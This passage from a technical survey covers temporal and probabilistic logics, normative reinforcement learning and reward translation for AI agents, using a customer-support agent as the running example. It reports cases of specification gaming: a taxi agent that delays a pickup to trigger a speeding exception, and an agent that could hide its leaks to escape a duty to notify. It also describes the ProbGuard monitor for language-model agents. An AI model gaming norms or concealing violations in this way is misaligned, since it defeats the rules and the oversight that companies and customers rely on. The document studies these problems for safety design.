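To measure this effect, Halder and colleagues gave a simple simulated system eight rules in order of priority and varied the number of levels. In one scenario, with five levels per rule covering violations from 0 to 10, the plans violated the rules by up to 0.9 more, averaged across the rules, than exact strict priority required. The planner violated the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the average error fell significantly as the total number of levels rose from 8 to 160.

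Coarse levels can help with contrary-to-duty rules. Suppose an agent that has leaked data should send a notice, but the notice has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of going to the wrong person and leaking data again. If privacy has exact strict priority, an agent that compares expected scores will never send the notice, because sending it raises the expected number of leaks from 1 to 1.0001. If those two numbers count as the same level, the agent will send it.

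Planners that use plain LTL usually score violations with weighted automata. Halder and colleagues consider this a serious limitation because the weights are not part of the logic. Their own method also needs choices that no formula supplies, including the priority order, the boundaries between levels and the relative weight of duration and distance. They say that a human safety operator or a verification system should approve even the least bad plan. Without approval, the car falls back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

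### Learning to minimise violations

A planner needs a model of what its actions will do, whereas in *normative reinforcement learning* an agent learns from experience to follow norms as well as to earn rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an agent that learns to estimate the expected reward and the expected number of violations for each action. The agent picks the action with the fewest expected violations and uses expected reward only to break ties.

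For example, a taxi has to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 but breaks a rule. Driving to a nearby parking spot has an expected reward of 80 at 70 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h. The taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h, because that has the highest expected reward of the legal options. Alcaraz advises against subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward, because a large enough reward could make any violation worthwhile.

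The norms can have conditions, so a contrary-to-duty rule can be written as "notifying is obligatory if there has been a leak". Avoiding leaks then means no violations, a leak with a notice means one, and a leak without a notice means two, which is the order the company wants. A second leak adds to the count. The supervisor checks one state at a time, so the state has to record that a notice is due. The designer must decide whether an overdue notice counts once or at every step. If it counts at every step, a notice ten steps late counts as much as ten leaks.

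The supervisor also handles exceptions, using arguments from several parties. A taxi company might argue that taxis may stop on the road, and the police might reply that this exception doesn't apply when there is parking nearby. If an exception holds, the agent commits no violation. Contrary-to-duty rules, which say what to do after a violation, must not cancel the violation. If a later notice counted as an exception to the ban on leaks, leaking and reporting would be as good as not leaking. Likewise, a court order is an exception in the Privacy Act, but destroying the data is not.

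Alcaraz tested the method on a simulated taxi in a grid of 100 cells, with rules against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The agent trained for two million steps and quickly learned to avoid violations. Its final policy earned 77 points, and the maximum without a violation was 79.

In another version, the agent lost no points for waiting before the pickup. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation by delaying the pickup until evening, when an exception allowed late taxis with passengers to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. It resembles the strategies that make an assumption false, but here the agent makes the condition of an exception true. A support agent could similarly avoid the duty to notify by preventing anyone from detecting its leaks, since the duty depends on the label `leak`.

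Some designers may find it too strict to put avoiding violations ahead of all reward, so the thesis also tests a version with a tolerance. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement and earned more. As with the earlier tolerances, violations can add up over many decisions.

In its basic form, the method treats all norms as equally important, so one leak is as bad as one late answer if both break a norm. The designer can weight or rank the norms, but this again requires judging how they compare. Expected counts also don't reflect how violations are spread across runs. A policy that leaks one record in every run has the same expected number of violations as one that leaks a thousand records in one run out of a thousand, so the agent has no preference between them.

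## Requirements about probabilities

A company might accept a leak in at most 1 per cent of its support agent's runs. A single trace isn't enough to tell whether the agent meets this limit. An agent that leaks once in a million runs could produce a trace with a leak, and one that leaks in half of its runs could produce a clean trace. The limit is a requirement on the policy, because the policy and its environment determine how likely each run is.

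No LTL formula can require that an agent leak in at most 1 per cent of runs. Two agents can have exactly the same set of possible traces even though one leaks in 1 per cent of runs and the other in 2 per cent. An LTL formula used as a constraint on every run holds for both agents or for neither. Requirements on the whole set of possible traces, such as those in HyperLTL, can't distinguish the agents either. The probability of satisfying `G ¬leak` does differ, at 0.99 for the first agent and 0.98 for the second, but the formula doesn't specify a minimum probability.

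### The grammar of PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the number into the formula. Its state formulas Φ are true or false at a state, and its path formulas φ are true or false of a run. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, give the standard grammar, which in slightly different notation is

$$\Phi ::= p \mid \neg\Phi \mid \Phi\wedge\Phi \mid \mathsf{P}_{\bowtie r}[\varphi] \qquad\qquad \varphi ::= \mathsf{X}\,\Phi \mid \Phi\,\mathsf{U}\,\Phi \mid \Phi\,\mathsf{U}^{\le k}\,\Phi$$

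Here ⋈ stands for a comparison such as ≥ or <, r is a fraction between 0 and 1, and k is a number of steps. The formulas describe Markov chains. A policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain by fixing the probability of each action. If the policy has memory, each history counts as a separate state.

- `P≥r [φ]` holds at a state if the runs from that state satisfy φ with probability at least r.
- `X Φ` and `Φ U Ψ` have the same meaning as in LTL, with state formulas in place of atomic propositions.
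- `Φ U≤k Ψ` also requires Ψ to hold within k steps.

As in LTL, `F Φ` abbreviates `true U Φ`. `P≥r [G Φ]` abbreviates `P≤1−r [F ¬Φ]`. A policy meets a requirement if the formula holds at the starting state. Three requirements for the support agent are:

- `P≥0.99 [G ¬leak]`: at least 99 per cent of runs never have a leak.
- `P≤0.01 [¬verify U (refund ∧ ¬verify)]`: the agent issues a refund before any successful check in at most 1 per cent of runs. Dantas and colleagues suggest a similar limit on data access without authentication.
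- `P≥1 [G(request → P≥0.95 [F≤5 answer])]`: with probability 1, whenever a request arrives, the chance of an answer within five steps is at least 95 per cent.

The last formula nests one probability inside another, and the inner one is the chance of an answer at the moment the request arrives. Suppose each chat has one request, 4 per cent of customers write in a language the agent can't read, and the agent answers everyone else at once. Then 96 per cent of chats get an answer, but the formula is false, because for the remaining customers the chance of an answer is 0 from the moment they write.

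If an agent has the same nonzero risk of a leak at every step, the probability that it never leaks is 0, however small the risk. Nesting can also be used to limit the risk at each step. `P≥1 [G P≥0.999 [X ¬leak]]` requires that the chance of a leak at the next step never exceed one in a thousand. An agent with a one-in-a-million risk at each step always meets this requirement, even after a leak, while an agent with a risk of one half doesn't.

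### How PCTL, LTL and PCTL* overlap

In PCTL, every temporal operator must appear directly inside a P operator. The formula `P≥0.9 [G(request → F answer)]`, which requires `G(request → F answer)` to hold with probability at least 0.9, is not in PCTL because its F is not directly inside a P. It belongs to PCTL*, whose path formulas can combine temporal operators as freely as LTL formulas can. PCTL* contains every PCTL formula, as well as `P≥q [φ]` for every LTL formula φ.

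Giving F its own P operator changes the requirement. Suppose that after each request, the chat breaks off with probability 0.1, and otherwise the agent answers. A second request can come only after the first answer.

| Requirement | Logic | One request | Up to two requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `P≥0.9 [G(request → F answer)]` | PCTL* | true (0.9) | false (0.81) |
| `P≥1 [G(request → P≥0.9 [F answer])]` | PCTL | true | true |
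| `P≥0.9 [G(request → P≥1 [F answer])]` | PCTL | false | false |

Some LTL formulas do have a PCTL counterpart. In a finite Markov chain, `P≥q [F G ¬leak]` is equivalent to `P≥q [F P≥1 [G ¬leak]]`, because every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves. In general, though, neither LTL nor PCTL can express everything the other can (Makarova and Abbas, 2025, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

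PCTL can nest one probability threshold inside another, so it can express requirements that thresholds on LTL formulas cannot. For example, suppose that at each of two support desks, a request arrives at step 0, nothing visible happens at step 1, and the agent answers at step 2 with probability 1/2 or else never answers. The first desk has a single database that works half the time, so at step 1 the chance of an answer is still 1/2. The second desk assigns the chat at step 1 to a database that always works or to one that never does, so the chance is already 1 or 0. Each trace has the same probability at both desks, and so does every LTL formula. But the PCTL formula `P≥1 [X P≥0.5 [X answer]]`, which requires the chance of an answer to be at least 1/2 at step 1 whatever has happened so far, is true only at the first desk. The requirement that shutdown always remain possible, `P≥1 [G P>0 [F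 off]]`, also uses nesting.

### A limit instead of a maximum

Consider four policies for the support desk:

| Policy | Runs without a leak | Wait per customer |
|---|---|---|
| hasty | 97% | 1 minute |
| quick | 99.2% | 2 minutes |
| careful | 99.9% | 10 minutes |
| extreme | 99.99% | 3 hours |

An agent that maximises the probability of `G ¬leak` uses the extreme policy. It makes every customer wait three hours to raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, and it would accept a wait of three weeks for the same gain, because the formula doesn't include waiting time. An agent that has to reach a probability of 0.99 and otherwise minimises the wait picks the quick policy. It needs both instructions, since the last three policies are equally good under the limit alone.

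If the agent can choose a policy at random for each run, it can cut the wait a little more. Using the hasty policy in one run out of eleven and the quick one in the rest gives a probability of exactly 0.99 and an average wait of 1.91 minutes. An optimiser has a reason to take all the risk that the limit allows.

A bare threshold of 0.99 also treats 0.99 the same as 1, and 0.989 the same as 0. If an outage makes 0.99 unachievable, the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer 0.98 to 0.5, and an agent that is still learning gets no credit for improvements that leave it below 0.99. Nor does the threshold limit how much data each permitted leak exposes, or prevent all the leaks from affecting the same few customers.

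Makarova and Abbas ask why a designer should require a probability of 0.5 and not 0.51. They answer that engineers often derive such figures from component failure rates and a broader case for what is acceptable.

### Why no expected score gives a threshold

Suppose the support agent sends a file through a secure channel with probability p and otherwise through one that leaks, so that only two traces are possible. The company requires p to be at least 0.5 and is otherwise indifferent. If some score f on traces produced this ranking, the agent's expected score would be

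$$J(p) = p\,f(\text{secure}) + (1-p)\,f(\text{leaky}).$$

Since p = 0.5 and p = 1 are equally good, J(0.5) = J(1), so the two traces must have the same score. But then J is the same for every p, and an agent that always leaks scores the same as one that never leaks. The argument works for any threshold above 0 and below 1.

Subramani and colleagues prove a result of this kind (Proposition 3.8). It applies to satisfaction probabilities, discounted rewards and the expected values of graded formulas, because each is an average of some number over runs. A threshold requires applying a function after averaging, such as one that gives 1 if the average is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

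An agent could maximise w times the probability of no leak, minus the wait in minutes, but no choice of the weight w solves the problem. Of the four policies above, the hasty one is best if w is below about 45.5, and the quick one is best for a range of weights above that. At the crossover, the two policies and all their mixtures tie, so no weight makes the mixture that just reaches 0.99 the only best policy.

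Thresholds also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, under which two equally good options remain equally good when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Here p = 0.5 and p = 1 are equally good because both meet the threshold. Mixing each half and half with p = 0 gives 0.25 and 0.5, and only 0.5 is acceptable. If the axiom is a standard of rationality, a threshold is a strange thing to want for its own sake. But a company that has promised a regulator 99 per cent need not be indifferent between 99 and 100. The threshold determines which policies the company may use, and it can rank those by another criterion.

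### Finding a policy

Checking a given policy against a PCTL formula is fairly fast. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) used a model of a pole on a cart with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Computing the best policy and checking it took 21 to 25 seconds for the formulas whose times the paper lists.

Finding a policy that satisfies a formula is much harder, partly because the policy may need memory and randomness. It may need memory because the current screen may not show what the agent has already done, as with the goal of issuing exactly one refund. It may need randomness when each chat can go to only one of two teams and the company requires `P≥0.4 [F team_A] ∧ P≥0.4 [F team_B]`. If nothing else happens by chance, an agent that doesn't randomise sends every chat to the same team.

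Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, summarise how hard the search is. "Any" in this table means that policies may use unlimited memory and randomness:

| Requirements | Policies | Finding a policy |
|---|---|---|
| several limits of the form `P≥p [G ¬a]` | any | polynomial time |
| several limits of the form `P≥p [F a]` | any | polynomial time |
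| PCTL | no memory or randomness | NP-complete |
| co-safe PCTL, where finitely many steps can confirm success | any | decidable, at very high cost |
| safe PCTL, where finitely many steps can reveal a violation | any | unknown |
| PCTL without step limits | any | unknown |
| PCTL with step limits such as U≤k | any | highly undecidable |
| PCTL with sums and comparisons of probabilities | any | highly undecidable |

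A "highly undecidable" problem is harder than deciding whether a program halts. The simple limits a company is most likely to want, such as a leak in at most 1 per cent of runs and a wrong refund in at most 2 per cent, are in the easy first row.

Papers disagree about whether the question for PCTL is open. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work for the claim that the problem is highly undecidable, and *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017) also calls it undecidable. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how PCTL is defined. The standard grammar includes step limits, which make the problem undecidable, but Ohlmann and colleagues leave them out.

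Chodil and Kučera prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary PCTL formula is satisfiable, meaning true in some Markov chain, even if its only temporal operators are F and G without step limits. Bordais and colleagues note that the satisfiability problem can be turned into a search for a policy, which suggests that the search is undecidable too. Chodil and Kučera's result also means that no algorithm can check every list of PCTL requirements for contradictions, although this is possible for LTL.

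Restricting the policies makes the search possible again. The *Tableaux* paper handles all of PCTL* when the designer fixes the policies' amount of memory in advance. Bordais and colleagues study formulas that impose a requirement with a step limit at every point of a run, such as a 95 per cent chance of reaching a good state within five steps. They give an algorithm for policies that use unlimited memory but no randomness, and prove that no algorithm exists if the policies may also randomise.

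### Keeping future risk low

Ohlmann and colleagues look for a middle ground with continuing PCTL (CPCTL), a part of safe PCTL that still allows nested probabilities:

$$\Phi ::= p \mid \neg p \mid \Phi\wedge\Phi \mid \mathsf{P}_{\ge q}[\varphi] \qquad\qquad \varphi ::= \Phi_1\,\mathsf{W}\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2)$$

It has no "or" and no "next". In its "weak until", Φ₁ must still hold at the step where Φ₂ becomes true. Setting Φ₁ to Φ and Φ₂ to a formula that is never true gives `G Φ`.

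A requirement in this language can favour a policy with more risk overall. For example, `P≥0.9 [G P≥0.985 [G ¬leak]]` requires that in at least 90 per cent of runs the chance of a future leak never exceeds 1.5 per cent. One policy puts half of all chats on a system with no risk and the other half on one with a 2 per cent risk. Another puts every chat on a system with a 1.2 per cent risk. The divided policy leaks in 1 per cent of runs and the uniform policy in 1.2 per cent, but the divided policy keeps the risk within the limit in only half of its runs. The uniform policy does so in 98.8 per cent of runs, so only it meets the requirement. Nesting can therefore stop an agent from concentrating the risk on a few customers, which a plain threshold allows.

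Their algorithm, CPCTL-VI, attaches a target to each probability in the formula. After an action, each possible next state gets its own target, and the average of these targets, weighted by each state's probability, must be at least the current target. For example, if the current target is 0.9 and the next step has two equally likely outcomes, the target can become 1 after one outcome and 0.8 after the other. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that the whole formula holds if every step satisfies such local rules. The policy's memory consists of the current targets.

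The algorithm finds targets that the agent can meet by starting from conditions that some policy can maintain forever with certainty and working backwards one step at a time. It eventually finds a policy whenever some policy exceeds every threshold in the formula by a margin. If no policy satisfies the formula, the algorithm as written runs forever, so it can't show that a requirement is impossible.

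They tested it on two small grids in which a robot has to avoid unsafe edges and the ground gets more slippery towards the left. The objective is to maximise the probability that the robot stays in positions from which it has at least a 60 per cent chance of avoiding the edges until it reaches its goal. On the 7 × 7 grid, a wall separates two corridors. The best policy takes the right corridor because the left one more often leads into high-risk positions, even though taking the right one makes the robot more likely overall to reach an edge. The method runs on these small problems, but the tests don't show how it scales, and there was no existing algorithm to compare it with.

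### Learning under a limit

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply PCTL to agents that also earn rewards. In their main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind, and each move goes in the intended direction only 70 per cent of the time. The shortest route passes over a playground, which the drone must avoid with probability at least 0.75. The policy that maximizes reward alone has a value of 142 and almost always breaks this rule.

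They changed the drone's policy in small steps. When each step was a compromise between raising the reward and raising the probability of avoiding the playground, that probability rose almost to 1 and the reward fell to just under 110. Another method raised the probability only while it was below 0.75 and otherwise raised the reward, ending with a probability close to 0.75 and a reward of almost 120. The drone gained about 10 per cent in reward by flying over the playground in roughly a quarter of its runs. That rate follows from the threshold of 0.75, which they chose for illustration and say should in practice come from a risk analysis.

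In a variant, the drone was allowed to fly over the playground if it also visited a checkpoint that inspects its cargo. Going through the checkpoint gave a reward below 40 because the drone's policy had no memory, so it couldn't switch to the faster route after the inspection.

They also tried a shield, which blocks actions that would violate the requirement, on 24 random grids. Agents that learned only from rewards while shielded came to depend on the shield. When it was removed, they met the requirement with an average probability below 0.2, when 0.75 was required. Agents that also learned to meet the requirement came much closer to 0.75, but on average they levelled off below it.

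Makarova and Abbas start from a policy that meets the requirement and change one action at a time, accepting a change only if it raises the reward and keeps the probability high enough. This method can stop at a policy that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. Occasional random changes help, but in an environment of only six states, with a required probability of 0.85, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. The requirement applies only at the start, but their test for an acceptable action applies the threshold at every state from which success is possible, so it may rule out some good policies.

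### Forecasting violations by language-model agents

Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only one treats safety probabilistically. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the chance of a future violation and intervenes before it happens. The designer picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state of a Markov chain, and the transition probabilities come from recorded runs. At each step, the monitor computes the probability of `G ¬unsafe` from the current state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

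They tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. The monitor could either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
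| stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The threshold determines when the monitor acts, and the share of safe runs can be higher or lower than the threshold. When the monitor issued warnings below 0.9, more than 10 per cent of runs were still unsafe, because the agent doesn't always follow a warning. But warnings gave a much better balance between safety and task completion than stopping the agent at the same threshold, which prevented it from finishing most tasks.

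Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a self-driving system in simulation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning before violations. With a threshold of 0.7, it gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so an alarm did not help predict a violation.

The forecasts assume that the future depends only on the current combination of facts. But a language model's behavior can depend on the whole conversation, so a manipulative message from twenty steps earlier can raise the risk without changing any of the facts the designer picked. More data doesn't correct the resulting error in the forecasts.

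Wang and colleagues also had little data, with only 30 runs to learn each chain. They calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95 per cent confident that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. An error of 0.1 would still be too large for testing a limit of 1 per cent. If a run is a single chat, a company could test such a limit without a Markov chain by counting leaks in trial chats. It would need 299 chats without a leak to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 for a limit of one in ten thousand. Both figures assume that the trial customers behave like real ones, including those who try to extract someone else's data.

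## Temporal formulas compared with rewards, and what can be learned

Most learning algorithms maximise rewards, so a designer usually has to convert a formula into rewards before an agent can learn from it. But formulas and rewards rank policies differently, and the conversion can't always remove the difference.

Suppose a support agent leaks data with probability α at each step, and the data counts as leaked from then on. The table compares the probability of satisfying `G ¬leak` with two rewards. Both give 1 for each step that begins before any leak. One applies a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and the other takes the long-run average.

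| α | Satisfaction probability | Discounted reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| one in a million | 0 | 99.99 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0 as soon as α is above 0, while the discounted reward falls gradually. Subramani and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.5) that no discounted reward can reproduce the formula's ranking. A tiny α hardly changes the near future, and discounting gives little weight to the far future, so the discounted reward must change continuously with α. If it gave all the leaky policies the same value, it would have to give that value to the safe policy too, which the formula ranks higher. The proof also covers reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards depending on their state, so letting the reward depend on what happened earlier doesn't help.

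Average rewards can reproduce that ranking, as the table shows, but they also have a limitation (Proposition 3.7). Suppose two policies both close a customer's account and then idle forever, but only one notifies the customer first. An average reward without memory depends only on the idling, so the policies tie. `F notify` separates them, and so does a discounted reward for the notice. An average reward can also separate them if a reward machine records the notice and gives a reward of 1 at every later step.

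### Rewards that fit only one environment

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a program, which should work on every input. In its example, a reward stops working when one probability changes. In a support-desk version of that example, the agent should answer without leaking anything first, `¬leak U answer`, and can use either of two tools. The old tool always leaks a record at the first step and answers at the second. With probability 1 − p, the new tool answers at the second step without leaking anything, but otherwise it gets stuck at the first step and leaks forever.

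The formula gives the old tool a value of 0 and the new one 1 − p, so the new tool is better for every p below 1. Now let the agent earn 1 for an answer and lose r for each leaking step, with a discount factor of 0.8. The two values are

$$\text{old: } 0.64-0.8r, \qquad \text{new: } 0.64(1-p)-4pr.$$

If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the new tool better. If p is 0.3, no penalty makes it better. The new tool's expected discounted number of leaking steps is 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the old tool, so a larger penalty makes the new tool worse by comparison.

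A company could reasonably prefer one certain leak to a 30% chance of endless leaks, so the reward isn't obviously wrong here. But a designer who wants exactly what the formula specifies can't express it with these rewards when p is 0.3. A reward machine fixes this example by tracking whether a leak has occurred and rewarding an answer only if none has.

### Why discounting breaks "eventually"

Memory doesn't fix every case, because a discounted reward also penalises delay. In reinforcement learning, the designer typically knows the states, the actions and the labelling function, but not the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that any discounted reward machine chosen with only this knowledge fails for some transition probabilities, where a policy that maximises the reward doesn't maximise the probability of satisfying the "eventually" formula.

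For example, suppose the agent can send a customer to a bot or to a queue. The bot answers at the next step with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses the customer for good. The queue takes one step to enter, and each later step brings an answer with probability q. The queue eventually produces an answer with probability 1, so `F answer` favours it for every q above 0. A discounted reward of 1 for the answer gives these values:

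| q | Factor 0.99: bot | Factor 0.99: queue | Factor 0.9999: bot | Factor 0.9999: queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.941 | 0.493 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 0.941 | 0.010 | 0.950 | 0.500 |

Raising the discount factor corrects the choice for q = 0.01 but not for q = 0.0001. For any discount factor, the agent will choose the bot over the queue if the queue is slow enough.

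The general proof applies to any discounted reward, however much memory it uses. In the first case, the bot always answers and the queue never moves, so the reward must favour the bot by some margin ε. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step T are together worth at most ε/2. In the second case, the queue moves so rarely that it almost certainly stands still until step T, and the bot fails very occasionally. The reward still favours the bot, since little has changed before step T, but the formula now favours the queue.

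A company might well prefer the higher-reward option, a 95% chance of an answer now, to a certain answer after ten thousand steps. In that case `F answer` was the wrong formula and should have included a deadline or a discount.

### Average rewards and "infinitely often"

A finite delay doesn't lower the long-run average reward. For `F answer`, a two-state reward machine is enough. It gives a reward of 0 at each step until the first answer and 1 at each step afterwards, so a run's long-run average is 1 if an answer ever comes and 0 otherwise. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula. For `G ¬leak`, the machine gives 1 until the first leak and 0 afterwards. Alur and colleagues state this as Theorem 2.

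`G F answer` is harder to express as a reward. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each answer. A policy that always answers at every thousandth step gets an average reward of only 0.001 per step, while a policy that answers at every step in 90% of runs and never answers in the rest gets 0.9. But the first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.9, so the first is better under the formula.

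Theorem 3 shows that every reward machine that reads only the labels, such as `answer`, has this problem in some environment. The machine has finitely many states, so during a long silence it must repeat a loop of states. Its average reward in any silent loop must be lower, by some fixed gap, than in any loop of constant answering, because otherwise it would fail to rank constant answering above permanent silence in some environment. If the silences between answers are long enough, the average reward for the whole run is close to that of a silent loop. The machine then ranks a policy that answers constantly with probability just below 1, and otherwise never answers, above one whose answers are rare but certain, although the formula ranks the second policy higher.

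Some translations avoid the problem by adding a parameter that the designer has to choose. Alur and colleagues describe a 2019 method that ends the run in success with a small probability 1 − λ each time the formula's automaton visits an accepting state. The agent maximises the probability of ending this way. If λ is close enough to 1, the best policy is also best for the formula, but how close it has to be depends on the unknown probabilities.

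Suppose one policy answers forever in half of all runs and never answers in the others. Its value is 0.5 for any λ below 1. Suppose another policy uses a system that breaks down permanently with probability 0.001 after each answer. This policy satisfies `G F answer` with probability 0, but with λ = 0.99 its value is 0.91, because most runs end in success before the breakdown. With λ = 0.9999 its value falls to 0.09, and the first policy correctly ranks higher. But if the system breaks down only once in a million answers, the same λ gives a value of 0.99 and the ranking is wrong again.

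### A translation that uses states and actions

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a translation to average rewards that needs no such setting. Its reward machine depends on the environment's states and actions as well as the labels, but not on the probabilities, so the result doesn't contradict Theorem 3. The translation solves the first of four open problems that Alur and colleagues listed.

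The paper first shows that average rewards without memory can't work, even if the designer knows every probability. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, which has the same structure as the goal of issuing exactly one refund. After the refund, the agent waits at the same screen forever, so its average reward is the reward for waiting, which is also the average for an agent that never issues a refund.

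The translation is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible. They combine the MDP with the formula's automaton and look for groups of combined states where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula. For each state in such a group, the translation prescribes one action, so that following the prescribed actions satisfies the formula with probability 1. The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step in the group while the agent follows these actions, and no reward ever again once the agent departs from them. Rewarding every step in the group regardless of the action would be a mistake, because the agent may be able to idle there without satisfying the formula.

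If a support agent needs 999 steps of preparation before each answer, it receives a reward of 1 at all 1,000 steps of the cycle. Its average reward is 1, the same as if it could answer at every step. A machine that reads only labels can't assign rewards this way, because it can't distinguish preparation from idling.

When the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records those that have occurred and uses the record to work out the prescribed actions. Each new transition updates the record and cancels the penalty for an earlier departure from those actions. Mistakes in the record don't last, because if a prescribed action has an outcome missing from the record, a run that keeps repeating the action will eventually produce that outcome with probability 1.

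The drawback is that the machine can be exponentially large. With ten combined states and two actions, there are 200 conceivable transitions and so about 10⁶⁰ possible records. The agent needs only 200 bits to store one record, but a learner that treats each record as a separate state may have far too many states to explore.

The choice of automaton also affects whether the translation into rewards needs extra memory. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that Rabin automata cannot, in general, be translated without memory beyond the automaton's own states. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. Suitable Büchi automata can be translated without extra memory. The 2024 translation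 also starts from a Rabin automaton, but its reward machine adds the memory needed.

### What a finite number of trials can show

A correct translation doesn't determine how long the agent will need to learn. Under the standard guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"), the designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. It must do so after a number of samples fixed in advance, which may depend on ε, δ, the objective and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

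For LTL, Yang and colleagues prove that a formula has such a guarantee in every environment exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it is true. `answer ∧ X answer` qualifies, and so does a ban on leaks during the first 100 steps. `F answer`, `G ¬leak` and `G(request → F answer)` don't. `G(request → X answer)` doesn't either, despite its deadline, because a request can go unanswered at any step, however late.

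The proof uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart. For example, the support agent might be at an error screen with two buttons. Pressing one restores the service with probability p, after which the agent answers. Pressing the other shuts the service down permanently with probability p. Otherwise, the screen stays as it was. In the first environment the left button restores the service, and in the second the right one does. The objective is `F answer`.

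1. In each environment, always pressing the correct button satisfies the formula with probability 1.
2. Any policy eventually leaves the screen with probability 1. A press that restores the service in one environment would shut it down in the other, so the policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1.
3. If ε is below one half, no policy is therefore within ε of the best in both environments.
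4. Until some press has worked, the learner sees the same thing in both environments. Whatever it does with this evidence, in at least one of them its chance of picking a good policy is at most one half.

Let p be one in a billion and let the agent try a million presses. The probability that at least one of them works is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^{6}}\approx 0.001.$$

In about 999 cases out of 1,000, the learner has no evidence about which button is which. Even if it always chose correctly after a press had worked, its chance of success in the worse environment would be at most about 0.5005. For a 90% chance in both environments, it needs at least

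$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples, which is about 1.6 billion for δ = 0.1. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 1.6 trillion. No number fixed in advance is enough for every p.

The argument still holds if the learner can restart whenever it likes, or even test any action in any state. It also extends to every formula without a fixed horizon. Such a formula has some repeating pattern that would make it true (or would make it false) if repeated forever, but a later change can always reverse that result. The proof puts the pattern on the waiting screen and one exit, and the change on the other exit. For `G ¬leak`, the waiting screen and one exit are free of leaks, and the other exit leads to a leak.

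A fixed horizon removes the difficulty because very rare events then hardly matter. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance at each step has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring within 100 steps. A learner that has never seen the event loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

Yang and colleagues also tested published algorithms that learn from LTL formulas. In the two-button environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. An attempt succeeded if the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. The theoretical minimum also rises, from 16 samples to 1,609. A second environment, adapted from an earlier case study, led to the same conclusion.

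The theorem concerns the worst-case environment. Alur and colleagues, who proved a similar result for safety objectives at about the same time, note that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. Some practical research now aims for agents that can follow formulas they didn't train on. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) evaluates such a method, GenZ-LTL, on 16 formulas, half in a grid of letters and half in a simulation where a robot moves between coloured zones.

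### Weaker guarantees

One workaround is to make assumptions about the environment. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the two-button problem disappears, because the agent knows where each button leads. Otherwise, a lower bound on the probabilities can help. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, pressing one button 2,302 times has at least a 90% chance of revealing what it does. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that gives a PAC guarantee for LTL when the designer supplies such a bound. They also cite an algorithm whose guarantee depends on knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

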